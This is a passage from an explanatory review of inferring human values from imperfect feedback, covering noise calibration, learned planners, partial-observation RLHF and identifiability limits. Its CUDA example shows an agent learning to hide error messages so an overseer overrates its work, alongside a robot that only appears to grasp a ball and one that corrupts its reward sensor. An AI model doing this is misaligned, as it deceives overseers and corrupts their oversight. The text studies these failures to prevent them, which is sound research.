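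Their main experiments take place on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. A reward function assigns a number to each of four colours, and all the reward functions have the same length, in the sense used by Virk and colleagues. The simulated overseer gives three kinds of feedback:

- In a *demonstration*, the overseer moves through the grid, making a Boltzmann choice at every step.
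- In a *comparison*, the overseer picks the better of two paths.
- In a *stop*, the overseer watches a path and chooses when to end it. The probability of each stopping time is proportional to exp(β × the reward collected by then).

In the calibration phase, the overseer gives feedback five times on each of four known reward functions. The program then finds the β that makes those 20 responses most probable. For example, if the responses were 20 comparisons that each had a gap of 1, 15 correct answers would give β = ln(15/5) ≈ 1.10. Next, the overseer gives feedback five times on a reward function that the program doesn't know, and the program uses the fitted β to infer which of 1,000 candidates it is.

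With only 20 answers, chance can change the estimate of β considerably. In the example, 13 correct answers would have given a β of 0.62 and 17 would have given 1.73. Ghosal and colleagues report mean errors in β of only about 0.05 to 0.06 for all three kinds of feedback. This looks optimistic for comparisons, because at β = 1 even the most informative gap would leave a typical error of about 0.3 after 20 answers. Each demonstration contains many choices, so demonstrations can give more precise estimates.

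The researchers scored each inferred reward by *regret*, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that an agent loses by pursuing the inferred reward instead of the true one. When the simulated overseers were very noisy, fitting β gave much lower regret than assuming β = 1, and did about as well as knowing the true β. When the overseers were more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 made the inferred reward values less accurate but increased regret only slightly.

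### Why trusting too much is worse than trusting too little

Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry mathematically. Suppose an overseer picks an option whose reward is lower than the best option's by some amount, d. Under the true reward function, the Boltzmann formula gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × d). When d is 1, this limit is 0.37 for an assumed β of 1 and 0.007 for an assumed β of 5. A program that assumes a high β therefore treats a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward function.

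Suppose an overseer compares ten pairs, each with a true gap of 1, and gets nine right. The program is choosing between the true reward function and one under which the overseer is indifferent, so that each answer is a coin flip. If the program assumes β = 1, the ten answers favour the true reward by about 16 to 1. At β = 5 the odds fall to about 6 to 1, and at β = 10 they are about 21 to 1 in favour of indifference. The one mistake then outweighs the nine correct answers, because a person with β = 10 would almost never make it. At β = 0.1 the odds still favour the true reward, but only by about 1.5 to 1, so the program needs more data.

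Another of their propositions is that the program's confidence rises with the assumed β. As β grows, the program puts more probability on the few reward functions under which the overseer's choice was the best available. This is appropriate when the overseer is careful but dangerous otherwise.

They also state that if the overseer never errs, the true reward is a best fit to the data whatever β the program assumes, so assuming a low β would do no harm with perfect overseers. The proof doesn't establish this, because it leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose A is better than B by 0.1 and a perfect overseer picks A. At β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 52%, while a reward function with a gap of 1 gives it 73%, so the wrong function fits better. The case for erring on the low side is still good, but it rests on the bound for mistakes and on the simulations.

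The harm from overestimating an overseer's reliability also depends on the kind of feedback. In one test, Baur and colleagues made the simulated overseer noisier than their program assumed. On two grids, the joint fit kept 90% of its usual performance when the extra noise was in the comparisons, but only 38% and 50% when it was in the demonstrations. Each grid came with 64 comparisons but only one demonstration, which probably explains much of the difference, because mistakes in a single demonstration can't average out.

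### When the errors aren't noise

Fitting β would be of limited use if it worked only for people who err exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts. Ghosal and colleagues therefore simulated overseers with systematic biases, building on the modified planning equations of Chan and colleagues. The program had no information about the biases and could only fit β. The researchers compared the result with the default of 1 and with a program given the exact bias.

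Fitting β helped with short-sighted overseers, with overseers who attend mainly to the most intense moments of an experience, and with overseers who had both biases. In the test with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the program that knew the biases, although the uncertainty on each figure was around 0.1. In many other settings, the fitted β did much worse than full knowledge of the bias. Fitting β made no difference for optimistic overseers.

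Fitting β works only if the value measured on one reward function also holds for others. It did for short-sighted overseers, whose fitted β was nearly the same whichever reward function the researchers used. The fitted value varied more for optimistic overseers, and when the optimism was extreme, no combination of β and reward function came close to reproducing their behaviour.

Under extreme short-sightedness, the program recovered the reward poorly even though the fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely. A person who hardly looks ahead acts in much the same way whatever they value, so nearly all the candidate rewards matched the behaviour equally well.

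The advantage of fitting β also depends on the default it is compared with. With short-sighted demonstrations, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought its results closer to those of the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse. Some of the benefit thus comes from trusting biased people less. A designer could get that part by fixing a low β in advance, which is a point in favour of a cautiously chosen fixed model.

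### Choosing what to ask

A low default works less well when a system also decides which questions to ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when the overseer is reliable, because the overseer picks one path out of all the possible ones. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even when the overseer was equally reliable at both.

A small invented problem illustrates why comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when the overseer is unreliable. In it, a few options reveal a lot about the overseer's values and many others reveal little. An unreliable demonstrator will usually land on one of the many uninformative options, whereas a comparison can leave those out and offer only two revealing ones. But the system has to guess which two to offer, and if it asks about something the overseer doesn't care about, the answer is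 worthless. It is therefore better to let reliable overseers choose freely.

To find out where an accurate β matters most, the researchers gave the program the correct values for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both, or for neither. In one setting, the simulated overseer was almost random at demonstrations (β = 0.1), very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and in between at stops (β = 1). The default of 1 overstated the reliability of demonstrations and understated that of comparisons. Correct values mattered most for choosing the questions, since a program with those values would request comparisons. In another setting, the default was 10, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Demonstrations were the right feedback to request anyway, so the correct values mattered most for interpreting the answers.

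A single low default for β can't solve the first problem, because if β is the same for every kind of feedback, the program can't account for one kind being much more reliable than another.

### Can people pursue a reward that someone gives them?

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants steered a dot with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and if they pressed nothing, the dot kept moving in its last direction. For the comparisons, they had unlimited time, a picture of each path and a count of the steps spent on each colour.

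For each reward function, the program fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four and then tried to infer the fifth. Fitting β beat the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and by a wider margin when the program chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), where participants were nearly perfect. These p-values call for some caution because the 35 trials came from only seven people, and results from the same person are likely to be similar.

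A more serious limitation is that participants could see the reward function on screen in every trial, even when the program had to infer it. The study therefore shows that calibration can correct for awkward controls when people follow a visible scoring rule, but it doesn't test whether a β measured that way still applies when people act on their own values.

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one can "incept" a reward function into a person's head, and that how to obtain β in practice is an open question. They cite earlier work in which this kind of calibration succeeded in a driving simulator, but expect it to be difficult in other settings.

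The measured β might not carry over to the real task. People may not fully adopt the reward they are given. For example, someone who is told that long answers are worth more points may still favour short ones out of habit, and the program will count this as carelessness. People may also be less certain about their own values than about a table of points. They would then make more errors in the real task than in the calibration, so the program would overestimate β, which is more harmful than underestimating it.

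The other reason is that calibration doesn't remove the scale ambiguity. It measures β per unit of the calibration reward, but not how much that unit matters to the person. The experiments fix the scale by requiring every reward function to have the same length. Outside the experiments, a person who cares three times as much about the real task as about the calibration points will choose as if their β had tripled, even if they are no more careful.

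Calibration is most convincing when the calibration task has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values, and when errors come from something it shares with the real task, such as a clumsy interface. Language-model raters can be tested on factual questions, but their accuracy on these may be a poor guide to how reliably they judge tone or helpfulness.

Ghosal and colleagues mention the alternative of fitting β to ordinary feedback while averaging over all the reward functions the person might have. This avoids giving anyone an artificial reward function for calibration. But ordinary choices determine only β times the difference in reward between the options, so the estimate of β will depend on how large the designers expected the rewards to be.

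## The case for learning how the overseer decides and what the overseer believes

Neither a fitted β nor a list of known biases captures the direction of an error that nobody has anticipated. In 2019, Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the whole planner from behaviour without naming any bias in advance. They concede that anyone who knew all the possible biases should use that knowledge, but they wanted to see how well a system could do without it.

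### A planner that a system can train and then invert

Their planner is a neural network called a value iteration network. It takes maps of the world and the rewards and outputs the probability of each move from each square. Ordinary value iteration solves the planning equation that Chan and colleagues modified. It starts with a guess at what every square is worth, updates each square using the best move available from it, and repeats until the values settle. The network runs ten rounds of a similar calculation, but training sets how much the neighbouring squares count. Training can therefore turn it, at least roughly, into a planner that gives too much weight to the risk of slipping or hardly looks ahead.

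The network is also differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to any number in the network or the reward map would change the predicted moves. This allows two kinds of training. If the rewards are known, the program adjusts the network until it predicts the person's moves, which gives a model of how the person plans. If the planner is known, the program keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward map until the predicted moves match the person's, which gives an estimate of what the person values.

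An algorithm cannot learn from scratch both what a person wants and how they plan, because a person who always walks towards green squares may like green, or may hate it and plan very badly. An impossibility theorem, covered in the next section, extends the problem to every possible reward function. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Each of their two algorithms adds one more assumption.

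Algorithm 1 assumes that the designers know the rewards behind the behaviour on some tasks, which serve as calibration data. It trains the network on those tasks, freezes it, and then infers the rewards on the remaining tasks.

Algorithm 2 needs no known rewards, but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It has three steps:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on random maps and train the network to imitate it.
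2. Freeze the network and use it to make a first estimate of the rewards behind the real person's behaviour.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit that behaviour better.

Starting from an optimal planner makes the third step likely to end at a sensible explanation near the starting point, rather than one in which the person seeks out what they hate.

### What learning the planner gained

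The tests used random 14×14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Of the twelve simulated demonstrators, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, and two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated, as Evans and colleagues use those terms). An overconfident demonstrator underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other six were copies of these with Boltzmann noise added.

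Each demonstrator supplied 8,000 policies, each covering a whole grid. Algorithm 1 received the true rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the rest. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with each inferred reward function and measured the share of the attainable true reward that this collected, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent and then froze it. This amounts to assuming a fixed model of the overseer. They also tried an exact planner, which solves a slightly smoothed version of the planning equation directly. The table splits their results by whether the demonstrator was noisy.

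| Planner used to infer rewards | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, Algorithm 1 | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, Algorithm 2 | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions, as the researchers had predicted, but most of the advantage seems to come from finding out whether the demonstrator is noisy. A designer who picked the better fixed assumption for each demonstrator would average 85.7%, and Algorithm 2 beats that by less than a percentage point.

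Algorithm 1 beats it by about four points, nearly all of which come from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. On those two, Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% and 98.8%, while the Boltzmann assumption scored 77.3% and 74.5%, so learning the planner seems to have corrected a systematic bias. Across the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 1's gains and losses against the better fixed assumption roughly cancel out.

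In this test, a system could also score well while ignoring systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming demonstrators were optimal worked well for noise-free demonstrators because most of them still ended up at the best square. Once a system knows where that square is, it can go there, stay, and collect nearly all the reward. Learning a bias might matter more on tasks where the whole route affects the reward.

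Algorithm 2 depends heavily on its near-optimal starting point. Without it, the same joint training earned an average of 2.6% of the attainable reward, even though it often predicted the demonstrators' moves better than the other versions did. A variant that alternated between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards scored −3.9%, meaning it incurred more in penalties than it earned in rewards.

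### What approximation cost

Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network that only approximates planning hurts performance far more than learning the planner helps it. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored 98.1% and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%. Their text reports 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but that figure matches the results column for the alternating variant. They define Algorithm 2 as joint training from a near-optimal start, and the column for that method shows 88.5%. On these figures, approximation lowers the score by about 10 to 11 points.

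Algorithm 1 gained about 10 points on average over the better of the two fixed assumptions, so "dwarfed" is too strong. The exact planner's assumption is true only for the optimal demonstrator. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, well below both learning algorithms, and it fell to 8.7% on the demonstrator that differed from the optimal one only by its Boltzmann noise. It probably treated stray moves as deliberate, as a system does when it assumes too high a β.

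Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner with Boltzmann noise built in, which would have been the most useful comparison because most designers who wanted a fixed model would use one. It might have beaten everything in the table. The results for the exact planner without noise suggest that, on these grids, misjudging a systematic bias lowered scores fairly little, while ignoring noise lowered them a lot. That planner modelled none of the five noise-free biased demonstrators correctly, but it still scored at least 96% on four of them and 87.5% on the short-sighted one.

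A practical system would also have to work with far less data, since no person could supply 8,000 complete policies for 14×14 grids. The algorithms can work from individual walks through a grid, but the paper reports no test of this, and it has no human subjects. The researchers expected their methods to become more practical as differentiable planners improved. In the meantime, they recommended a middle ground between learning everything and assuming everything.

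### Learning only part of the planner

Some later work takes that middle approach by assuming the general form of the planner and learning one part of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that a person has one reward function but plans to different depths in different situations. Outcomes beyond the planned steps count only through a separate, learned estimate of how good the situation is where the plan ends. Similarly, a chess player might calculate three moves ahead and then judge the resulting position by feel.

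These assumptions come from experiments on people. In a three-stage choice task, a weighted mix of strategies with different planning depths fitted people's choices better than any single strategy. In another task, models in which people stop searching early explained the choices better than a model in which they plan to the end.

A planner of this kind is much less flexible than a general network. Looking fewer steps ahead can make a person miss a large reward, but it doesn't make them pursue what they hate, so the model mostly rules out the perverse explanation of the walk towards green squares. However, it cannot represent a bias unrelated to foresight.

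*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes a similar approach to attention. It draws on research into how people simplify a task before planning and how limited visual attention affects what they leave out. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not have noticed the cyclist, but a model that doesn't account for attention would have to treat the close pass as indifference or noise.

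Other approaches keep the Boltzmann formula but let β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes recent methods that adjust β to the difficulty of each judgement, which they estimate from signals such as clicks and time spent. Varying β requires much less data than learning a planner, but it still doesn't model errors that consistently lean in one direction.

People also change, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality assumes their policy is fixed. A planner learned during an overseer's first week may therefore be out of date by the tenth.

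### Overseers who see only part of what happened

Even a perfect model of the planner would give a wrong interpretation of an overseer who is mistaken about what the AI did. If standard RLHF treats choices based on a partial view as judgements of what happened, it trains the AI to maximise apparent value. Lang and colleagues show how this goes wrong in two small examples.

In the first, a fuller version of their hidden-error example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, and the overseer dislikes this enough to subtract another 1 when it happens. If the attempt succeeds half the time, its true value is

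- with honest logging: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5
- with errors hidden: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3

After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, as it would if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped. If the overseer considers these two explanations equally likely, they value the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, and training selects it over honest logging. Honest logging would look better only if the overseer put the probability of a hidden failure above five-sixths. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with simulated feedback, the agents' behaviour switched at the point their formula predicted.

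They call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if it looks better to the overseer than the truly best policy does, and if it also makes the overseer overestimate its results by more on average. The definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything.

The second example produces the opposite problem. An agent has installed the programming language Python, worth 1, and can try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5, failure subtracts 1, and each happens half the time. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which shows that the installation worked but subtracts 1 because the overseer doesn't want to read it. Installing with the default log is actually the best choice, at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, compared with 2.5 for the detailed log and 1 for stopping after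 Python.

A sceptical overseer might think there is only a 10% chance that a log with no mention of NumPy means the installation succeeded. That log then looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. Stopping after Python always produces that log, so it also looks worth 1.5. The quiet installation produces it half the time and a visible error the other half, so it looks worth only 0.75. The detailed log looks worth its true 2.5, so training selects it. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where a policy is worse than the best one but the overseer underestimates it less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting justifying last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

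No level of trust makes the quiet installation look best, because it always looks half as good as not trying to install NumPy. For example, if the overseer gives a 90% chance that the quiet log means success, the log looks worth 5.5, and the agent does best by skipping NumPy and taking the credit.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case in which the best-looking policy is not truly best, provided that what happened fully determines what the overseer sees. The idea is simple accounting. For any policy,

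apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. The overseer therefore overestimates more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates less, which is overjustification. Both can happen together, as when the trusted agent skips NumPy.

The one exception is an ideal overseer who knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. Such an overseer would judge every policy correctly on average, even without watching it. Real overseers rarely know exactly how a system behaves while it is still in training.

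### What feedback reveals when the beliefs are known

If designers knew what the overseer believed after seeing each log, they could put those beliefs into the choice formula and solve for the values behind the overseer's choices. In the sceptical version of the NumPy example, the quiet log looks worth 1.5, and feedback on other logs shows that stopping after Python is worth 1. If the designers also know that the overseer sees a 10% chance of success after a quiet log, then 1.5 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × v, so a quiet success is worth v = 6.

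Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and the version that modelled the overseer's beliefs chose the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, because the feedback did not determine which policy was best. The tests were small, and the conditions were favourable because the overseer was simulated and the program received its exact choice probabilities and beliefs.

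In the remaining case, the agent went on hiding CUDA errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded errors. If the overseer thinks the agent would have discarded them in a quarter of these successes, then adding 3 to the value of those successes and subtracting 1 from the value of the rest changes the expected value of the log by 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. The overseer would make the same choices with either set of values, so no amount of feedback can show which set is the overseer's, but an agent that optimises the altered values will discard errors.

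They call the set of such invisible changes the *ambiguity*. A change belongs to this set if some reward function could produce it and if, whatever the overseer sees, the change averages to zero under the overseer's beliefs. Even unlimited comparisons determine the value of each possible course of events only up to the ambiguity and a constant added to every value. The ambiguity can affect which policy is best, though the constant doesn't. In one of their examples, some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would.

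If there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong belief model is tolerable. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause at most proportional errors in the inferred values. But the constant of proportionality can be large when the overseer's beliefs barely distinguish one set of values from another.

### Modelling beliefs as features

The main practical obstacle is writing down these beliefs. In Lang and colleagues' model, the overseer assigns a probability to every complete sequence of events that could have produced a log. Nobody does this for a log with thousands of lines. Lang and Forré replace the sequences with *features*, the aspects of behaviour that an overseer cares about, such as whether the robot grasped the ball.

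Their belief model has two main parts. One gives the true strength of each feature in each course of events, and the other gives the strength that the overseer believes it has after seeing some observation. The overseer also attaches a fixed value to each feature, which the system has to infer. The true value of what happened is

(true strength of feature 1) × (its value) + (true strength of feature 2) × (its value) + …

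and the overseer's score is the same sum with believed strengths in place of true ones. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the overseer reports this score directly and without noise. All the unreliability then lies in the beliefs.

The robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball shows how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two features, "ball grasped" and "hand near ball", and that the evaluator values a grasp at 10 and nearness at 0. The evaluator scores three videos:

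| Video | True features (grasped, near) | Believed features (grasped, near) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 10 |
| Hand in front of ball | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 10 |
| Hand beside ball, gap visible | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

A system that takes the scores at face value fits them using the true features. Fitting only the first two videos gives nearness a value of 10 and grasping a value of 0, so the robot has no reason to grasp. The third video contradicts these values, because its true features are the same as the second's but its score is 0. The least-squares fit to all three videos gives each feature a value of 5, which still rewards the robot for hovering.

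A system with the correct belief model instead uses the features the overseer believed were present. The first two videos then give the same equation, that a grasp and nearness together are worth 10. The 10 could belong to either feature until the third video shows that nearness is worth 0, which means a grasp must be worth 10. When the system applies these values to what really happened in the second video, it gives the hovering hand 0.

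Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no ambiguity remains. A model is complete if every combination of true features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the overseer believes in at some point. The overseer can therefore be wrong often, as long as the beliefs are varied enough. In the example, the evaluator's belief about the video of the hovering hand didn't need to match its true features, because the evaluator held the right belief about another video.

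Missing data matters more when the overseer never notices a feature. In another of their examples, a reviewer scores four pieces of code and overlooks the only security vulnerability among them. Since the reviewer never believes a vulnerability is present, the scores contain no information about how bad one is, and a reward function that favors vulnerabilities fits the scores as well as the true one. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the reviewer spots resolves this ambiguity, even if the reviewer still misses the first vulnerability.

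Designers therefore need to include cases in which the overseer can recognise each important problem, and to know which cases the overseer gets wrong. Collecting more scores on code whose flaws nobody notices would not help.

### Belief models that do not have to be exact

Designers don't have a list of the features people care about, let alone what people believe about them. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model can replace the true one. They define one belief model as *covering* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the other allows. A covering model may use finer or stranger features than the overseer does. If it is also complete, any values that reproduce the overseer's scores will give the correct value for everything that could happen.

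A model flexible enough to cover the true one leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and usually more. A two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a button illustrates this. An evaluator sees the grid only from below, so they can tell left from right but not how high up the hand and the button are. They care only about whether the hand presses the button. The hand and the button can be arranged in sixteen ways, or three if rotations and mirror images count as the same.

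A covering model can treat all sixteen arrangements separately, as long as it gives mirrored and rotated versions equal rewards. The evaluator's scores then determine the values completely. Without this requirement, the model could add 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 for pressing in its upside-down version. The evaluator can't tell the two apart and considers them equally likely, so the changes cancel out and the scores stay the same. Some knowledge about the overseer's values therefore has to come from outside the feedback.

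### Building a belief model from an AI system

Lang and Forré propose using a large, pretrained AI model to supply the features. When such a model processes a text or video, it produces a long list of internal numbers. Research on sparse autoencoders, tools that break these numbers down into recognisable concepts, suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of the numbers. If this holds for the features that overseers care about, nobody needs to list those features, because it is enough that they exist inside the model.

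The procedure uses two versions of the model. The first is given everything that happened and represents the true features. The second is given only what the overseer saw and should represent what the overseer believed. The system learns weights that predict the overseer's scores from the second version's internal numbers. It then applies the same weights to the first version's numbers to score what really happened, and trains the AI on those scores.

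In the robot hand example, the second version would receive only the evaluator's video, so it should represent the ball as grasped. Training would set the weights to give this representation a high score. The first version would also receive the simulator's record of where the hand and ball were, so it would represent the ball as not grasped, and the same weights would give the hovering hand a low score.

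The hard part is making the second version as mistaken as the overseer. The simplest case is when the overseer lacks information that no amount of skill could recover. The two versions can then be the same model with different inputs, and the method is close to ordinary RLHF. The main change is that the reward model receives only what the raters saw while it is trained on their judgements, but receives all the information when it later scores the AI's behaviour.

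Hiding information isn't enough if the AI model is better than the overseer at interpreting the same video. The model might notice from a shadow that the hand is not touching the ball. The weights would then learn that hovering earns high scores, which is the original error. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the second version to think like a typical human evaluator, or training it further to do so. They also suggest using an earlier, less capable checkpoint of the same model, in the hope that it misses what people miss.

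By its own account, the most speculative part of the proposal is using a model told to think like an evaluator as a stand-in for the overseer. The model may write what an evaluator would write while still representing the truth internally. The proposal cites research in which simple tests on a model's internal numbers sometimes detected that a statement was true even when the model's output denied it. This would help with catching lies, but such a model would be useless as a stand-in for a mistaken overseer. Other work gives some reason for hope. A model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments developed internal numbers that also helped to predict brain activity in people doing the same task. Using a model from an earlier training stage as the stand-in has a different weakness, because its blind spots may not match a person's.

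Another difficulty is that comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the learned scores may all be off by the same constant. This is harmless if the features' total strength is the same in every case, but the internal numbers of real models don't meet that condition. Lang and Forré leave the question of how much this matters to experiments.

Their paper contains no experiments. They suggest starting with simulated overseers whose beliefs are known, since the ambiguity can then be calculated in advance and compared with what the system learns. A separate test of the key assumption could use a sparse autoencoder to check whether a model told to think like an evaluator stops representing what the evaluator would have missed.

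## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

On the fourth view, fixing β, fitting it and learning the planner all rely on an assumption that cannot be learned from any amount of observation. Some ambiguity about the person's values remains even for a system that knows exactly how the person plans.

### Potential shaping

Suppose someone is either at home or at a café. Each hour they stay where they are or go to the other place, and each hour of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 0.9. Here are two accounts of what they value:

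| Action | Enjoys being at the café | Enjoys arriving at the café |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Travel to the café | −2 | 7 |
| Stay at the café | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the café | 0 | −10 |

On one account, the bus fare costs 2 and each hour at the café is worth 1. On the other, the trip is worth 7, the hours at the café are worth nothing, and leaving is painful. On both accounts, setting off now is better than waiting an hour by 0.7, and staying at the café is better than leaving by 3.7. A perfect planner therefore acts the same way on both accounts, and a Boltzmann planner makes the same errors equally often.

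The general recipe is *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each situation s, and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (average Φ of the next situation)

The right-hand column uses Φ = 0 at home and Φ = −10 at the café, so the trip becomes −2 + 0 − 0.9 × (−10) = 7. Along any sequence of actions, the potential added in each new situation cancels the amount subtracted on the way there, leaving only the potential of the starting point, which the person can't change.

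*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states the full result, which goes back to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. If a person chooses by the Boltzmann formula and accounts for their own future noise when planning, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The result assumes a fixed β, so the scale ambiguity is additional.

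The difference between the two accounts matters once circumstances change. Suppose the café starts sending everyone home after an hour. Someone who enjoys being there would now lose 2 by making the trip and gain only 1 from the hour, so they stop going, but someone who enjoys arriving keeps going. A system that had observed the person only before this change could not predict whether they would stop.

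Economists have studied this problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their solutions. Part of the difficulty is that behaviour provides fewer numbers than the reward function contains. In the café example, it provides one probability at home and one at the café, but the reward function contains four numbers. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation is already known. In a model of when to replace bus engines, for example, the anchor is replacement, because the price of a new engine is known. The choice probabilities then give the differences between the actions' long-run values, the anchor rewards determine the values themselves, and the remaining rewards can be calculated from those values.

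The choice of anchor determines what the person appears to enjoy. If staying at home and leaving the café are both worth 0, the person enjoys being at the café. If staying at home and staying at the café are both worth 0, they enjoy arriving. Both fit the behaviour perfectly. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor can give wrong predictions in a new environment. Their warning is more relevant than Kang's point to an AI system that will act on the inferred reward somewhere new.

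More data can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments determines their reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. In the example, watching what the person does after the opening hours change would be enough.

If no more data is available, a system can keep every reward function that fits and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. After the café changes its hours, the loss from a pointless trip is about 1.1 if the person enjoys being there, and the loss from a missed trip is 7 if they enjoy arriving, so the system would send them to the café. This approach is useful only while the set of candidate reward functions is limited, which it isn't when the planner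 is unknown.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system that has to infer both a person's reward function and their planner. As in Christiano's thought experiment, the system can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so watching them would provide no new information. Asking the person what they want wouldn't help either, because their answer is also behaviour that the system can already predict.

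An agent's policy is not enough to identify its reward function. For any policy, we can define a planner that outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives, so every reward function is consistent with the policy.

Such a planner seems contrived, but it is one of three simple explanations that fit any behaviour at all. Suppose a rater compares answers about arithmetic, which they can check, and about tax law, which they can't. On arithmetic they pick a correct answer over a wrong one. On tax law they pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. Most people would say that the rater values correct answers and was misled by the tone, but the same two choices have other explanations:

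| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one | Picks the correct answer if able to check, otherwise the confident one |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Makes these two choices whatever the reward |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for whatever the rater picks, 0 for the alternative | Always picks the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for whatever the rater picks, 0 for the alternative | Always picks the lowest reward |

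Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three *degenerate*. A system that adopted the ordinary explanation would try to answer correctly on both subjects. Under the indifferent explanation, it would have no reason to prefer any answer. Under the maximiser, it would give correct arithmetic and confidently wrong tax advice, and under the minimiser, wrong arithmetic and correct tax advice.

Standard methods already allow something close to the maximiser. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it fits any Boltzmann chooser perfectly. That reward function only restates the person's behaviour, including their mistakes.

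### The half-of-worst-case bound

A system that can't rule out any reward function might still look for a way of acting that is tolerable under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show how little such a system can guarantee, using a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The theorem is about agents whose reward signal may be false, such as a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If every kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

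The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the mirror image each true reward r becomes 1 − r. The corruption changes to compensate, so the agent receives the same signals in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way.

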